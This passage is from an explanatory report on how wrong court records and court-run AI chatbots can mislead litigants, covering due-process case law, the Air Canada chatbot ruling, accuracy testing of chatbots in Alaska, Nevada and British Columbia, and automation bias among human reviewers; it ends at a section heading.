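### Arrests on warrants that were no longer active

The best-documented harm from wrong court records comes from ordinary case-management software. The main lawsuits concern Odyssey, a system from Tyler Technologies, which also supplies Tarrant County's docketing software. They allege software defects and human error, not AI. Most of the people affected were criminal defendants, who lost their liberty rather than their homes, but as in the tenant's case, the record didn't show what a judge had decided.

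Alameda County, California, switched to Odyssey on August 1, 2016. KQED's *Alameda County Public Defender* reports that the public defender, Brendon Woods, then filed a motion listing 26 cases of mistaken warrants, late releases and wrong orders to register as a sex offender. KQED later reported that his office had counted 51. One man told NBC Bay Area that police arrested him at home in front of his parents. A judge had dismissed his drug case after he completed treatment, but the dismissal never reached the new system.

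In North Carolina, officers arrested Kevin Spruill three times in 2023 on one warrant they had already served. Each time, he needed hours to convince them that the system was wrong, according to *The Company That Built eCourts Will Pay North Carolinians for Problems* (Hewlett, 2026).

| Place and launch | Allegations | What a judge found | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alameda County, 2016 | Arrests on cancelled warrants, late releases, wrong registration orders | The software had led to unlawful arrests and searches | No order to fix it |
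| Shelby County, Tennessee, 2016 | Negligence and breaches of constitutional rights affecting people in jail | No finding of liability; the defendants denied wrongdoing | $4.9 million settlement |
| North Carolina, from 2023 | Repeat arrests on the same warrant, extra days or weeks in jail | The claims were plausible enough to continue | Settlement with Tyler in 2026, with no admission of wrongdoing |

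The Alameda ruling is the only one of the three in which a judge accepted that the software had caused unlawful arrests. The judge still ordered nothing, reasoning that clerical errors would happen with any system and that the laws on reporting case information set no 24-hour or end-of-day deadline (quoted in Low 2017, a repost of an Ars Technica report). Woods disagreed, and the Alameda County Public Defender's *Petition for Writ of Mandate* argued that the Fourth Amendment protects people from arrest on recalled warrants. The judge's reasoning would also make it hard for the tenant to complain about the docket, because an order entered a day late may break no rule.

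Shelby County "lost" potentially thousands of people in its system during the launch of its jail tracking software, according to the Daily Memphian's *Settlement would pay millions to those wrongfully jailed in software rollout* (2021). Dries's *County Commission approves $2.45M settlement in jail tracking glitch lawsuit* reports that the county commission approved $2.45 million, half of the total settlement. A judge in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Tennessee gave the settlement final approval in *Powell v. Oldham* (2021), five years after the launch.

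The North Carolina suit began in May 2023. The *Complaint* (2023) alleged that the defendants knew of similar failures elsewhere and went ahead with no failsafe. In 2025 Judge William Osteen let the case continue against Tyler and the Mecklenburg County sheriff, the Associated Press (2025) reported. Osteen noted in his order that within four days of the Mecklenburg launch, 66 people had stayed in jail too long, according to The Assembly. But he was deciding only whether the claims were plausible, and he warned that his findings on Tyler's duty were preliminary. The defendants mostly blamed human error. The state also argued that holding someone on a warrant that looks valid does not by itself violate due process, according to the Carolina Journal's *Judge allows eCourts lawsuit to proceed against vendor, Mecklenburg sheriff*.

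*The eCourts Legal Saga May Be Over* (Hewlett, 2026) reports that Tyler settled in September 2026, subject to a judge's approval. Potentially hundreds of people will receive payments. The Assembly reported that Tyler had maintained the claims had no merit, and that the claims against the sheriff were still pending in June.

In August 2025 the BBC reported that a fault in the case-management software used by the courts service in England and Wales had caused evidence to disappear from view. The service said its own investigation had found no case in which this changed the outcome.

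These failures count against a strict lookup, since the system that Spruill's arresting officers trusted accurately displayed its record. Checking each output against that record would not have helped either. Testing and monitoring did find faults in North Carolina. Officials logged more than 573 software defects in the weeks after the first launch. Eight days before Mecklenburg County's launch, its chief district judge warned of a problem between the warrant and case systems, but the launch went ahead. The evidence therefore favours system-level checking, provided that someone who sees a bad test result can stop the launch.

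### What a notice has to do

The Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments bar the government from taking a person's life, liberty or property without due process of law. The U.S. Supreme Court set the standard for notice in *Mullane v. Central Hanover Bank & Trust Co.* (1950). A New York bank had pooled 113 trusts, worth nearly $3 million, and asked a court to approve its accounts. Approval would end the beneficiaries' right to challenge how the bank had managed their money. The bank told them about the case only through a newspaper notice, which ran for four weeks and named the trusts but not the beneficiaries.

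In Mullane v. Central Hanover Bank & Trust Co. (1950), a bank notified trust beneficiaries of a court case only through a newspaper, which complied with New York's statute. The Supreme Court held that this was enough for beneficiaries whom the bank could not trace, but that the bank should at least have written to those whose addresses it had. Notice must be "reasonably calculated, under all the circumstances," to tell people about the case and let them object. It must also convey the required information and leave a reasonable time to appear. A "mere gesture" is not enough, and the method must be one that someone who actually wanted to inform the absent person might choose.

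An AI-generated summons that gives a tenant the wrong date would fail the Mullane test, because the date is part of what the tenant needs to know. Mullane therefore gives supporters of human review a good argument for checking first notices. A clerk who compares the date with the judge's order before posting the summons is doing what someone who wanted to inform the tenant would do, and the check takes about a minute.

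But the Court judged a method by whether it was reasonable, not by "the possibility of conceivable injury". A court could argue that a program meets that standard if it copies dates into a fixed form and staff test it and sample its output, even if a clerk doesn't read every summons. The argument would be weaker if staff knew of a recurring fault and did not fix it.

The U.S. Supreme Court applied Mullane to evictions in *Greene v. Lindsey* (1982). Kentucky let process servers post eviction papers on a tenant's door, though the servers knew that children and other tenants sometimes tore the papers down. The Court held that the state had deprived the tenants of property without due process because it did not give them adequate notice before the final eviction orders. If officials know that a method of notice fails in practice, that therefore counts against using it alone. A court is in a similar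 position if it announces late date changes only on a docket that it knows runs hours behind.

### Weighing the tenant's home against staff time

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) provides the usual method for deciding how much procedure the government owes someone. Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968, and the agency reviewed the case in 1972, starting with a questionnaire. The Court held that the agency did not need to hold a hearing before stopping the payments.

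It reached that answer by weighing three factors, which the U.S. Supreme Court lists in its summary of the case. They are the private interest at stake, the risk of a wrong decision together with the probable value of a further safeguard, and the government's interest, which includes cost. For the tenant they might come out like this:

| Factor | Wrong hearing date | Wrong filing fee |
|---|---|---|
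| Private interest | The home, if a default judgment follows | A few dollars or a second trip |
| Risk of error and value of a further check | High just after a judge moves a hearing; a check helps if it looks beyond the docket | Low; staff can check one list of fees for everybody |
| Cost to the court | Staff time for each case, perhaps outside office hours | Very little |

Checking an answer is worth far more when an error could lead to a default than when it would misstate a small fee. The Court did not reduce the due process test to a formula, but one common reading is that a safeguard is worth having if the loss, multiplied by the reduction in the chance of that loss, exceeds the safeguard's cost. As a rough example, suppose a default would cost a tenant $6,000 in moving costs and higher rent, and a check lowers the chance of it from 1 in 100 to 1 in 500. The reduction is 0.8 percentage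 points, so the check is worth $48 per answer. A clerk on $50,000 a year costs about $24 an hour, so a five-minute check costs $2. If the error is instead a fee that is wrong by $30, the same check is worth 24 cents.

So the Mathews factors support a separate check of each hearing date and a single check of the fee list. Evening cover would not change this conclusion much. Four extra hours cost about $96, or roughly $19 per person if only five people ask about a hearing that night. But the $48 figure holds only if the check finds the error, and a clerk who consults the same late docket won't find it.

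Mathews therefore supports human review in general less than it supports review against a better source. It supports safeguards that involve no human reviewer, such as faster docketing, just as strongly.

An incomplete answer about fees can also put a tenant's home at stake. If the chatbot quotes a fee for filing a response but doesn't mention that people with low incomes can ask the court to waive it, a tenant with $40 may not file at all. A court that sorts questions by topic would probably class a question about fees as harmless.

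Under Mathews, it also matters how easily someone can undo a mistake. Eldridge could still have a hearing after his benefits stopped, and would have received back payments if he won. A tenant who misses a hearing and gets it reopened the next day has lost little, but a judge can hardly undo an eviction once someone else has moved in. Supporters of system-level checking can therefore rely on Mathews when a litigant can correct a mistake quickly, but not when a tenant learns of it only during the eviction.

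### When the tenant only asked a question

This doctrine may not apply to the chatbot at all. Mullane and Mathews concern the procedure the government owes a person before it takes something away. The tenant has already received a summons with a date on it. The chatbot's answer takes nothing away, and no rule required the court to offer a chatbot. In *Walker v. City of Hutchinson* (1956), the U.S. Supreme Court tied the duty to proceedings that "may directly and adversely affect" a person's legally protected interests, and asking a chatbot a question is not itself such a proceeding.

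The tenant has two replies. One is that the judge's default ruling does take something away, and that notice must be adequate "under all the circumstances". If the court correctly announced a hearing and then told the tenant through its website that the hearing was canceled, those circumstances include both messages. This seems a fair reading of Mullane, though neither Mullane nor Greene involved a correct notice that the court later contradicted.

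The other reply is stronger but applies to fewer courts. If people can learn of a new date only from the online record, as at the court that stopped phoning and emailing parties in 2018, that record is the notice, and Mullane should govern it. A chatbot that people use to read the record is then part of how the court gives notice. Courts that want to treat the chatbot as only a convenience should keep telling parties about date changes some other way.

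If the enquiry falls outside due process, the Constitution does not determine which of the three positions applies to most chatbot answers. That is then a policy choice, and it depends heavily on who will bear the loss.

### Relying on a judge, an official or a docket

In *Bowles v. Russell* (2007), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that a litigant had appealed too late, even though he had met the deadline in a judge's signed order, which is about the most reliable source a litigant could have. Keith Bowles, whom an Ohio jury had convicted of murder, wanted to appeal after losing a federal challenge to the conviction. A judge extended the time to appeal by 17 days, until February 27, but the law allowed only 14. Bowles filed on February 26, two days after the legal deadline.

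The Court dismissed the appeal because Congress had written the time limit into a statute. Such a limit is "jurisdictional", meaning that a court has no power to hear a late appeal, however good the excuse. Bowles's lawyer said he "didn't bother to check" the date, according to the ABA Journal's *Deadline-Error Case Overrules Precedent*. Justice Souter, dissenting, called this treatment "intolerable" and a "bait and switch", according to the ABA Journal's *Prisoner Loses Mistaken Deadline Appeal*.

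Before *Bowles*, litigants could cite two Supreme Court cases from the 1960s that excused people in "unique circumstances", such as reliance on a judge's mistake. In *Hollins v. Department of Corrections* (1999), a federal appeals court extended that excuse to a litigant whose lawyer relied on PACER, the federal courts' online docket, which had failed to show a final order. *Bowles* overruled the 1960s cases, so a federal litigant who misses a statutory appeal deadline can no longer count on this excuse.

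The Bowles rule does not cover every deadline. In *Hamer v. Neighborhood Housing Services of Chicago* (2017), a judge had again allowed more time than the rules permitted. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the deadline was not jurisdictional because it appeared only in a court-made rule, so the other side could waive or forfeit its objection. After such an error, a litigant's ability to proceed may therefore depend on whether Congress or a court set the deadline, which few people without lawyers would think to ask.

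The Ninth Circuit has also allowed a late appeal by ordering the trial court to enter its judgment again, which restarted the time to appeal. In that case, *Washington v. Ryan*, a prisoner's lawyers had filed one day late. The court relied on Rule 60(b), which lets federal courts reopen judgments for reasons such as mistake or excusable neglect. The lawyers had shown no bad faith, and the delay did the state little harm. Five judges dissented, arguing that the majority had ignored *Bowles*. A litigant who missed a deadline because a court gave them wrong information would seem to have a better excuse than these lawyers, who had received no such information.

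For the tenant, Rule 60(b) or its state equivalent is the more useful authority. Because the tenant missed a hearing rather than an appeal deadline, a trial judge can usually set aside the default if the tenant had a good reason for missing it and acts quickly. But the judge has discretion, and the tenant has to know the remedy exists, file the right form and prove what the chatbot displayed.

A litigant who gets a wrong answer from a person is not necessarily better off than one who gets it from an AI system. In 1974 a woman named Hansen spoke for about 15 minutes with Don Connelly, a Social Security official, who wrongly told her that she didn't qualify for a benefit. She applied later and lost some of the payments she could have had. In *Schweiker v. Hansen* (1981), reproduced in the Social Security Administration's *SSR 81-29*, the Supreme Court refused to make the agency pay them. Connelly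 had also failed to follow the agency's manual, but the Court found that this was less than "affirmative misconduct".

Hansen invoked estoppel, which stops a party from relying on a rule after misleading someone about it. A *Cornell Law Review* article, also titled *Schweiker v. Hansen*, explains that American courts have traditionally refused to apply estoppel against the government. Using a contractor to give the advice makes little difference. In *Heckler v. Community Health Services* (1984), a health-care provider had relied on advice from Travelers, an insurer that handled Medicare payments for the government. The U.S. Supreme Court let the government recover money it had paid the provider, because the provider had not shown the reliance and loss that estoppel requires. A court could cite that case if a chatbot run by its vendor misinformed a litigant.

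Hansen is weaker authority against the tenant than it looks, because the Court was protecting public money from claims that Congress had not authorised. A tenant who asks a judge to reopen a default wants a hearing, which costs the treasury little, although it causes the landlord some delay.

A judge wrote the wrong date in Bowles, and an official gave the wrong answer in Hansen, so these rulings are weaker support for human review than they may seem. A strict lookup would have repeated the error in Bowles by copying the judge's February 27 date. Bowles does support keeping chatbots away from appeal deadlines, because a litigant who relies on a wrong one may have no remedy. A clerk or lawyer can explain that the safest date is the earliest one the statute could mean.

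### Suing the court or its vendor

If a judge won't reopen the case, the tenant could try to sue, but often the vendor is the only possible defendant. The North Carolina plaintiffs dropped their claims against court officials after the state's highest court extended governmental immunity to court clerks. Judge Osteen dismissed the claims against the Wake County sheriff, who also had immunity. Someone misled by a permitted chatbot would have no remedy under the procedure in India's draft regulation 52.

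Courts disagree about the vendor's duty. Osteen found it plausible that Tyler owed a duty to people arrested because of its software. In Missouri, property owners alleged that Tyler's negligence had left some people without timely notice of higher tax assessments, according to Justia's *State ex rel. Tyler Technologies, Inc. v. Chamberlain*. The state's Supreme Court ordered the trial court to dismiss those claims. BCLP (2024), the law firm that represented Tyler, reports that the court reasoned such a duty would extend to an unknown number of people and discourage companies from taking government contracts. The tenant's case is closer to the Missouri one, in which a contractor's alleged failure delayed official notices. Osteen's ruling involved jail, which may have made a duty easier to accept.

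### Air Canada's chatbot

A private company found it harder to avoid responsibility. When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that passengers could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. It also linked to a page with the airline's policy, which excluded claims after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied for the refund, but did not receive it.

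In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal treated wrong information from an airline's chatbot as negligent misrepresentation. That claim requires a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, negligence in making it, reasonable reliance, and loss. Air Canada denied liability for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the company's website and the company was responsible for everything on it. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of $812.02.

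The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a website against another. That reasoning would help the tenant, because a correct docket elsewhere on the court's site would not excuse a wrong chatbot answer. Moffatt had no lawyer but did have a screenshot. Without one, the tenant may need the court's own log to prove what the chatbot said.

But the tribunal based the duty of care on a commercial relationship, and the tenant is not the court's customer. Courts and their staff also have immunities that an airline lacks. Business Law Today notes that Moffatt is not a court decision and that American judges need not follow it. The case still shows how an ordinary consumer rule would treat the chatbot's mistake. Under that rule, an organisation can let a chatbot answer without a person reading each reply, if it takes reasonable care to keep the replies accurate and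 pays when it fails to. The rule fits system-level checking better than mandatory review of each reply.

### What a disclaimer changes

Air Canada also pointed to terms in its tariff, the contract that governs its fares. It did not produce those terms, so the tribunal never decided whether they would have protected the company, and Moffatt does not establish that disclaimers fail.

A disclaimer mainly affects whether it was reasonable to rely on the answer, which is also an issue when a judge decides whether to excuse a missed hearing. "This chatbot may make mistakes" applies equally to every answer, so it gives the tenant no particular reason to doubt the one they received. A judge could more fairly expect the tenant to enquire again after a warning that the docket leaves out orders received since 2 p.m., if anyone was available to answer.

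A disclaimer should make little difference to an official notice. If a court announces a change to a hearing only through an online system marked "for convenience only", and the system serves as notice, its information has to meet Mullane's standard. If the system doesn't serve as notice, the tenant has received no notice of the change. The court can't sensibly hold the tenant to the online date and also disclaim responsibility for it when it is wrong.

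This supports limiting the system to dated docket entries. A lookup can attach a precise warning to the entry it shows. A chatbot that writes freely can also display a warning, but the tenant may reasonably give more weight to a direct sentence such as "Your hearing has been postponed" than to the warning in grey text below it.

### Europe's rule on official mistakes

European human rights law comes closer to making courts bear their own mistakes. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair hearing, which includes practical access to a court. In *Platakou v. Greece* (2001), the Greek courts had rejected a woman's claim as late because a bailiff made an error in serving her papers. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation because she should not have lost her case through an official's mistake.

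In *Zubac v. Croatia* (2018), the same court explained that it considers who made a procedural error and normally makes that side bear the consequences. The applicant lost because her own side was mainly responsible for the errors. So the rule doesn't excuse everyone who misses a deadline, and a government could argue that the tenant should have kept to the date on the summons.

Neither case involved a chatbot, but a wrong answer from the court's own website looks more like the bailiff's error than the litigant's. A judge who followed this approach would probably reopen the tenant's case, and the court would pay for a second hearing. That makes letting a tested chatbot answer on its own easier to justify than under Bowles, where the tenant could do exactly what a judge's order allowed and still lose.

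## How often automated court answers are wrong

The case for letting a chatbot answer without review depends on both how often it is wrong and who bears the loss. If it misinformed one tenant in ten, a court could hardly defend leaving its answers unreviewed, even if judges readily reopened cases. If the rate were one in 10,000, few courts would pay someone to read every answer first.

Tests of legal chatbots tend to use general questions, such as which form to file, rather than questions about a live case. A chatbot that explains every form correctly could still give a tenant an outdated hearing date.

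### Alaska's probate chatbot

Alaska's courts run a family law helpline where employees explain matters such as divorce and protective orders. Stacey Marz, the court system's administrative director, wanted a low-cost equivalent for probate, the court process for passing on a dead person's property. According to NBC News' *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn’t go smoothly* (2026), the Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA) was meant to let people describe their situation and get the help a human facilitator would give. The National Center for State Courts gave an initial grant, and LawDroid, a legal technology company, built the chatbot. The team expected to finish in three months but needed more than a year.

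The team restricted AVA to the court's own probate material, but its answers still included made-up facts. When testers asked where to get legal help, it suggested the alumni network of Alaska's law school, though Alaska has no law school. Aubrie Souza of the National Center for State Courts, who worked on the project, told NBC News that the team had trouble with hallucinations whichever model it used.

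An Alaskan might recognize the law school as an error, but would find a made-up legal rule much harder to spot. AVA also inferred incorrect legal principles during testing, according to Cyberjustice Laboratory's *AI as a Gateway to Justice*, a summary of a webinar about the project. The team responded by vetting all the reference material in advance.

These faults partly reflect the models of the time. *Chatbots for justice* (Runyon, 2025) reported that the team was comparing ChatGPT4 with Claude Sonnet 3.5, and much stronger models have since replaced both. A newer model is less likely to invent a law school, but it can still give an incomplete answer if the court's web pages leave something out.

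To test AVA, the team wrote 91 questions about probate. Team members asked the chatbot each one, recorded the reply and judged how accurate and clear it was. LawDroid then refined the answers. Jeannie Sato, the courts' director of access to justice services, told NBC News that the full set took too long to run and mark because people had to review the replies. The team cut the set to 16 questions, including some AVA had previously got wrong, some complicated ones, and some basic ones that users would probably ask often.

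Both lists are public. The long one, in Court Leader's *AVA Test Questions* (2026), has 89 numbered questions, two of which repeat earlier ones word for word. Some, such as "Can you represent me?" and "My husband hits me," are ones a probate chatbot should not try to answer in full. Court Leader's short list has 16 questions, although Court Leader's Advantage mentions 15.

Marz usually accepts imperfect technology and improves it after launch, but she thought AVA needed to be "100% accurate" because people could harm themselves or an estate by acting on a wrong or incomplete answer. The court eventually lowered its goal. Marz said the team was no longer confident that a chatbot could do what the human facilitators do, though better models might change that.

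AVA opened to the public in January 2026 and was still available in May on the Alaska Court System's *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA)* page. The court system does not appear to have published any accuracy results since the launch.

The court's description of the tool is much more modest than the original plan. The Alaska Court System's *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* explains that AVA cannot give legal advice, tell people what to do in their case or predict what will happen in it. It also cannot file documents, review a will or a completed form, or answer questions about other types of case. It "may make mistakes", so each answer links to the court web pages behind it, and the court asks users to check them. A link to a particular page is more useful than a general warning, but it won't help if AVA left out a condition that is on a different page.

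### What a perfect score can prove

Suppose the court drew the 16 questions at random from everything the public asks, and AVA answers all of them correctly. Let p be the share of all the public's questions that AVA gets wrong. The chance that it gets one question right is 1 − p, and the chance that it gets n right in a row is (1 − p)^n.

A perfect score on n questions is unlikely if the error rate p is large. The usual 95 per cent upper limit is the value of p at which a perfect score would happen only 5 per cent of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For 16 questions that is about 17 per cent, so AVA could pass the whole test and still get about one answer in six wrong in use.

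| Questions, all answered correctly | Highest plausible error rate | Chance of a perfect score if the true error rate is 5 per cent | Marking time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 17 per cent | 44 per cent | 1 hour 20 minutes |
| 42 | 7 per cent | 12 per cent | 3.5 hours |
| 91 | 3 per cent | 1 per cent | 7.5 hours |
| 299 | Just under 1 per cent | Almost zero | 25 hours |

For larger tests, dividing 3 by the number of questions gives nearly the same limit. If the chatbot gets one answer wrong, the number of questions needed to show an error rate below 1 per cent rises from 299 to 473. No test, however long, can show that a chatbot is 100 per cent accurate.

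A chatbot that misinforms one user in 20 would pass a 16-question test almost half the time. Alaska cut its test from 91 questions to 16, which saved about six hours per round but made it much more likely to miss an error rate of that size. The shorter test is still useful for checking whether old mistakes have returned with a new model.

Alaska's test cannot support even the 17 per cent limit, because staff picked the questions by hand. They included some that AVA had already got wrong, which makes the test harder than ordinary use. But LawDroid had also refined AVA's answers to the test questions, so AVA may do better on those than on new ones. Nobody knows which effect is larger. New Jersey's chatbot became less accurate when more employees tried it, which suggests that unfamiliar questions can lower accuracy a great deal.

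The formula also assumes that each question is a separate test. The short list has both "Which bills do I pay first?" and "Which creditors do I pay first?", and a chatbot that gets one right will probably get the other right too. A language model can also answer the same question correctly one day and incorrectly another.

Alaska could avoid most of these problems because it keeps transcripts of AVA's conversations. Staff could mark a fresh random sample of 299 answers each round. Runyon recommends setting aside at least 30 per cent of one employee's time to maintain a chatbot's content and evaluate its output. That is about 12 hours in a 40-hour week, so one round would take roughly two weeks. The Alaska Court System says it may ask outside organisations to audit AVA's answers and publish a report, which would be better still.

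India's draft regulations could require a random sample of this size before class approval. A national government can run much larger tests. Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes two public pilots of a British government chatbot in which more than 10,000 people asked 26,000 questions. The team measured accuracy, reliability, speed, safety and user trust.

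### Nevada's chatbot and its real users

The strongest evidence about a court's own chatbot comes from Nevada, where auditors used real conversations. Porcaro, D'Antuono and colleagues (2026) examined a tool for people with family law or probate cases in *Audit Report for Nevada Self-Help Chatbot*. The chatbot is part of a self-help website that also covers guardianship, adoption and name changes (Supreme Court of Nevada, *Nevada Judiciary Expands Free Legal Resources with Self-Help Website*).

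The auditors, a Duke University law professor and students, rated the answers in 1,462 user sessions on a five-point scale. The top grade, "helpful and actionable", required a correct answer and a next step the user could take. The bottom grade, "harmful", was for incorrect or misleading answers that might hurt someone who followed them. Duke Law's *Making AI Legal Self-Help Tools More Useful* (2026) reports that about 46 per cent got the top grade and 1 per cent the bottom one.

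One per cent is about 15 sessions. That is low for a tool that people ask about custody and domestic violence, but not low enough to ignore, and the court would probably not have heard about most of them without the audit. The other 53 per cent of answers fell between the two extremes, so some people may have left with nothing they could use, even though the chatbot told them nothing dangerous.

Real sessions also include messy questions that test writers tend to leave out. Keith Porcaro, who led the audit, told Duke Law that people bring emotional and incomplete stories, which can lead a chatbot to give an irrelevant or incorrect answer. The auditors recommended that Nevada's chatbot recognise high-risk situations better and suggest specific help, such as calling 911 or child protective services.

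### The 99 per cent claim

Beagle+, a Canadian chatbot that explains everyday legal problems, has a reported accuracy of 99 per cent. People's Law School, a nonprofit in British Columbia, runs it, not a court, though discussions of court technology often mention it alongside AVA. It uses retrieval from the school's own websites.

Before launch, three lawyers marked Beagle+'s replies to 42 difficult questions from real people. Seventeen of the questions had no answer on the websites, to test how Beagle+ would respond when its sources didn't cover a question, according to People's Law School's *How to test a GenAI chatbot* (2025). A reply counted as safe if it was accurate on points that affected someone's rights or next steps, so a slightly wrong agency name did not make it unsafe. The lawyers separately graded how useful each reply was.

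The school published results for seven versions from autumn 2023, including these five:

| Model and instructions | Safe | Unsafe | Very unsafe | Very valuable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, first instructions | 35 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4, first instructions | 37 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4, second instructions | 41 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4, third instructions | 40 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| GPT-4-turbo, third instructions | 41 | 0 | 1 | 25 |

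A stronger model and better instructions both seem to have helped, and the number of very valuable replies rose from 1 to 25 within about six weeks. But the number of bad replies doesn't measure how serious they are. The first GPT-4 version gave five unsafe replies and no very unsafe ones, while the last version gave only one bad reply, which was very unsafe. For eviction hearings, a court might reasonably prefer a version that makes more small mistakes but no dangerous ones.

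People's Law School's *Beagle+ fetches access to justice* (2025) gives a timeline in which accuracy rose from 70 per cent in April 2023 to 80 per cent in October, 90 per cent in December and 99 per cent at the launch in February 2024. The timeline evidently uses a different measure of accuracy from the lawyers' test, and the school doesn't define it. The lawyers marked 41 of 42 replies from one October version as safe, which is 97.6 per cent, while the timeline gives 80 per cent for that month. The 99 per cent figure also cannot come from a single run of the test, because the highest possible score below 100 per cent is 41 out of 42.

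The school's figure for the period after launch is better evidence. Its lawyers reviewed every conversation, not just a sample, and judged 99 per cent legally accurate. Cyberjustice Laboratory says experts reviewed more than 5,300 interactions, which would mean about 50 had problems.

The figure still depends on the school's own lawyers, who were marking a product built on the school's content. It is also for an older model. People’s Law School's *Beagle+* page now lists the model as ChatGPT-5.4, which may well do better, but the 2024 reviews don't measure any improvement.

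Beagle+ also suggests a compromise between reading every answer before release and checking a sample. Its users got their replies immediately, and lawyers read all of them later. The team responded to about half of the faults by changing the underlying web content and to the other half by giving the model new instructions. Reading every answer later takes roughly as much staff time as reading it before release. It protects the next person who asks, but it comes too late for the first person who gets a wrong answer, unless someone contacts them.

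### Tests designed to find failures

Some tests show that a chatbot can fail badly but don't measure how often it does. The best-known example is The Markup's test of New York City's MyCity chatbot. In March 2024 the news outlet reported that the chatbot had told landlords they could refuse tenants with housing vouchers and employers that they could take workers' tips, both of which are illegal in the city. The answers were alarming, especially on an official website, but reporters looking for problems don't ask a random sample of questions. The chatbot also ran on technology that is now well out of date.

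More recent models still make serious mistakes on legal questions. In 2026, the nonprofit Georgia Appleseed tested general-purpose chatbots on school disputes for *We Tested the AI Chatbots Georgia Parents Are Already Using*. Individual raters flagged five of the twelve replies as potentially harmful, for example because a parent who followed one could miss a deadline. Three of the flagged replies came from ChatGPT, one from Claude and one from Gemini. However, one model correctly described a Georgia bill within weeks of the legislature passing it, which a chatbot from 2023 would have been unlikely to do without a search tool.

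Twelve replies are too few to rank the products or estimate how often they give harmful answers. Even if the twelve had been a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 15 to 72 per cent. The chatbots also weren't limited to a court's own documents, so their failures are better evidence about the tools people might turn to after a court's chatbot refuses to answer than about the court's chatbot itself.

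### The comparison with clerks and helplines

A 1 per cent rate of harmful answers might be higher than a good clerk's or lower than a busy helpline's. Porcaro told Duke Law that organisations should judge an AI tool against the other ways they could inform people. But the published accounts of the Alaska, Nevada and British Columbia tests do not describe anyone putting the same questions to court staff. Alaska wanted AVA to match its human facilitators but decided that it could not, apparently on the judgment of people who knew both services and without a measured score for either.

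Two comparisons with legal professionals come closer. Vals AI (2025), a company that evaluates AI products, compared several of them with lawyers on legal research questions. The products' average score was higher than the lawyers' on 150 questions (75 per cent of the total), by an average of 31 percentage points. This is good evidence against assuming that a person will be more accurate. However, legal research is different from the work a court clerk does every day, such as telling a tenant which counter to go to.

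In 2024, 79 per cent of Beagle+ users rated it helpful. People's Law School also compares this figure with a Canadian government survey in which 77 per cent of people found legal professionals helpful, but the two groups had different problems and answered different surveys.

A court could properly compare its helpline and chatbot by having testers put the same questions to both, then giving the transcripts to markers who don't know which is which. It would need roughly 430 answers from each to have an 80 per cent chance of telling a 5 per cent error rate from a 10 per cent one. Telling 1 per cent from 2 per cent would take about 2,300 answers from each, and marking them all would take nearly 400 hours. A small trial could therefore show that a chatbot is much worse than staff, but not that it is as good.

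The markers should also count unanswered questions. A clerk who isn't sure can promise to find out and call back, which is neither a correct answer nor an error. A chatbot that guesses at those questions will answer more of them than the clerk and get more wrong.

### Why these rates don't apply to a hearing date

None of the questions on either AVA list is about the status of a live case. The closest on the long list is "Can I attend the hearings remotely?", which has one general answer. Alaska gives out hearing dates through a separate service. According to the Alaska Court System's *Court Guide Text Hearing Reminders FAQ*, anyone can text a case number to sign up for a reminder on the afternoon before each hearing. If a judge postponed the hearing after the reminder went out, the reminder would be wrong even though no chatbot was involved.

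A chatbot's error rate on case status questions depends partly on how quickly the court updates its records. Suppose 200 people each ask about a different hearing the evening before it takes place. Judges rescheduled 10 of those hearings that afternoon, and clerks entered only 6 of the changes in time. Software that copies the docket perfectly will give 4 wrong answers, an error rate of 2 per cent. Among the 10 people whose hearings changed, the error rate is 40 per cent. If the court published only the 2 per cent figure, it would mostly be describing the other 190 people, who already had the right date on their summons.

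Marking such answers also takes a different method. Staff can write down the right probate form once, because it may stay the same for years. But the right answer about the tenant's hearing changed on Monday afternoon, so staff would have to compare the saved reply with the docket and any order the judge had signed by then. A program can check the docket, so people would need to check only the orders.

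A court should also separately sample answers about hearings that have just been moved. In the example, only 50 of every 1,000 randomly chosen answers would concern such a hearing. Staff would learn more about the tenant's risk by checking 100 answers about these hearings than by checking 1,000 random ones.

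## Whether human reviewers catch the errors

If a chatbot gives one wrong answer in 100, a reviewer has to read all 100 and notice the wrong one to protect litigants. Texas Bar Practice's *Responsible AI Use for Judges* calls human verification "essential" for every judicial use of AI, but it also warns that people tend to trust AI responses without validating them. The stronger this tendency is, the fewer errors human verification will catch.

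### Why people approve wrong output

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms of automation bias. People overlook problems that an automated system fails to flag, and they act on its advice when the advice is wrong. A clerk makes the first mistake by ignoring a notice because the software didn't send it to the exception queue, and the second by approving a notice for Tuesday even though the judge's order for Thursday is open in another window.

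A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey covered aviation, medicine and the military. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), it found that people skip independent checks most often when they have a lot to think about. A court clerk who approves notices between visitors to the counter may have too little time and attention to check them.

Clerks probably also find it harder to read carefully when errors are rare, so their review may become more careless as the software improves. If 2 per cent of notices are wrong, a clerk who checks each one properly finds no error 49 times out of 50. If only 0.2 per cent are wrong, a clerk who spends a minute on each notice could easily work a full day without seeing an error.

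Reviewers also can't rely on clumsy writing as a sign of error, because a language model's wrong sentences are as well written as its right ones. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* argues that fluent explanations make the output more credible. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls this plausible but found no study that tested it directly. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports a better-supported effect, that people defer more to an AI when its output is harder to verify. A clerk can easily verify a hearing date if the signed order is one click away, but can't verify a translation into a language they don't read.

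### Green's critique of oversight rules

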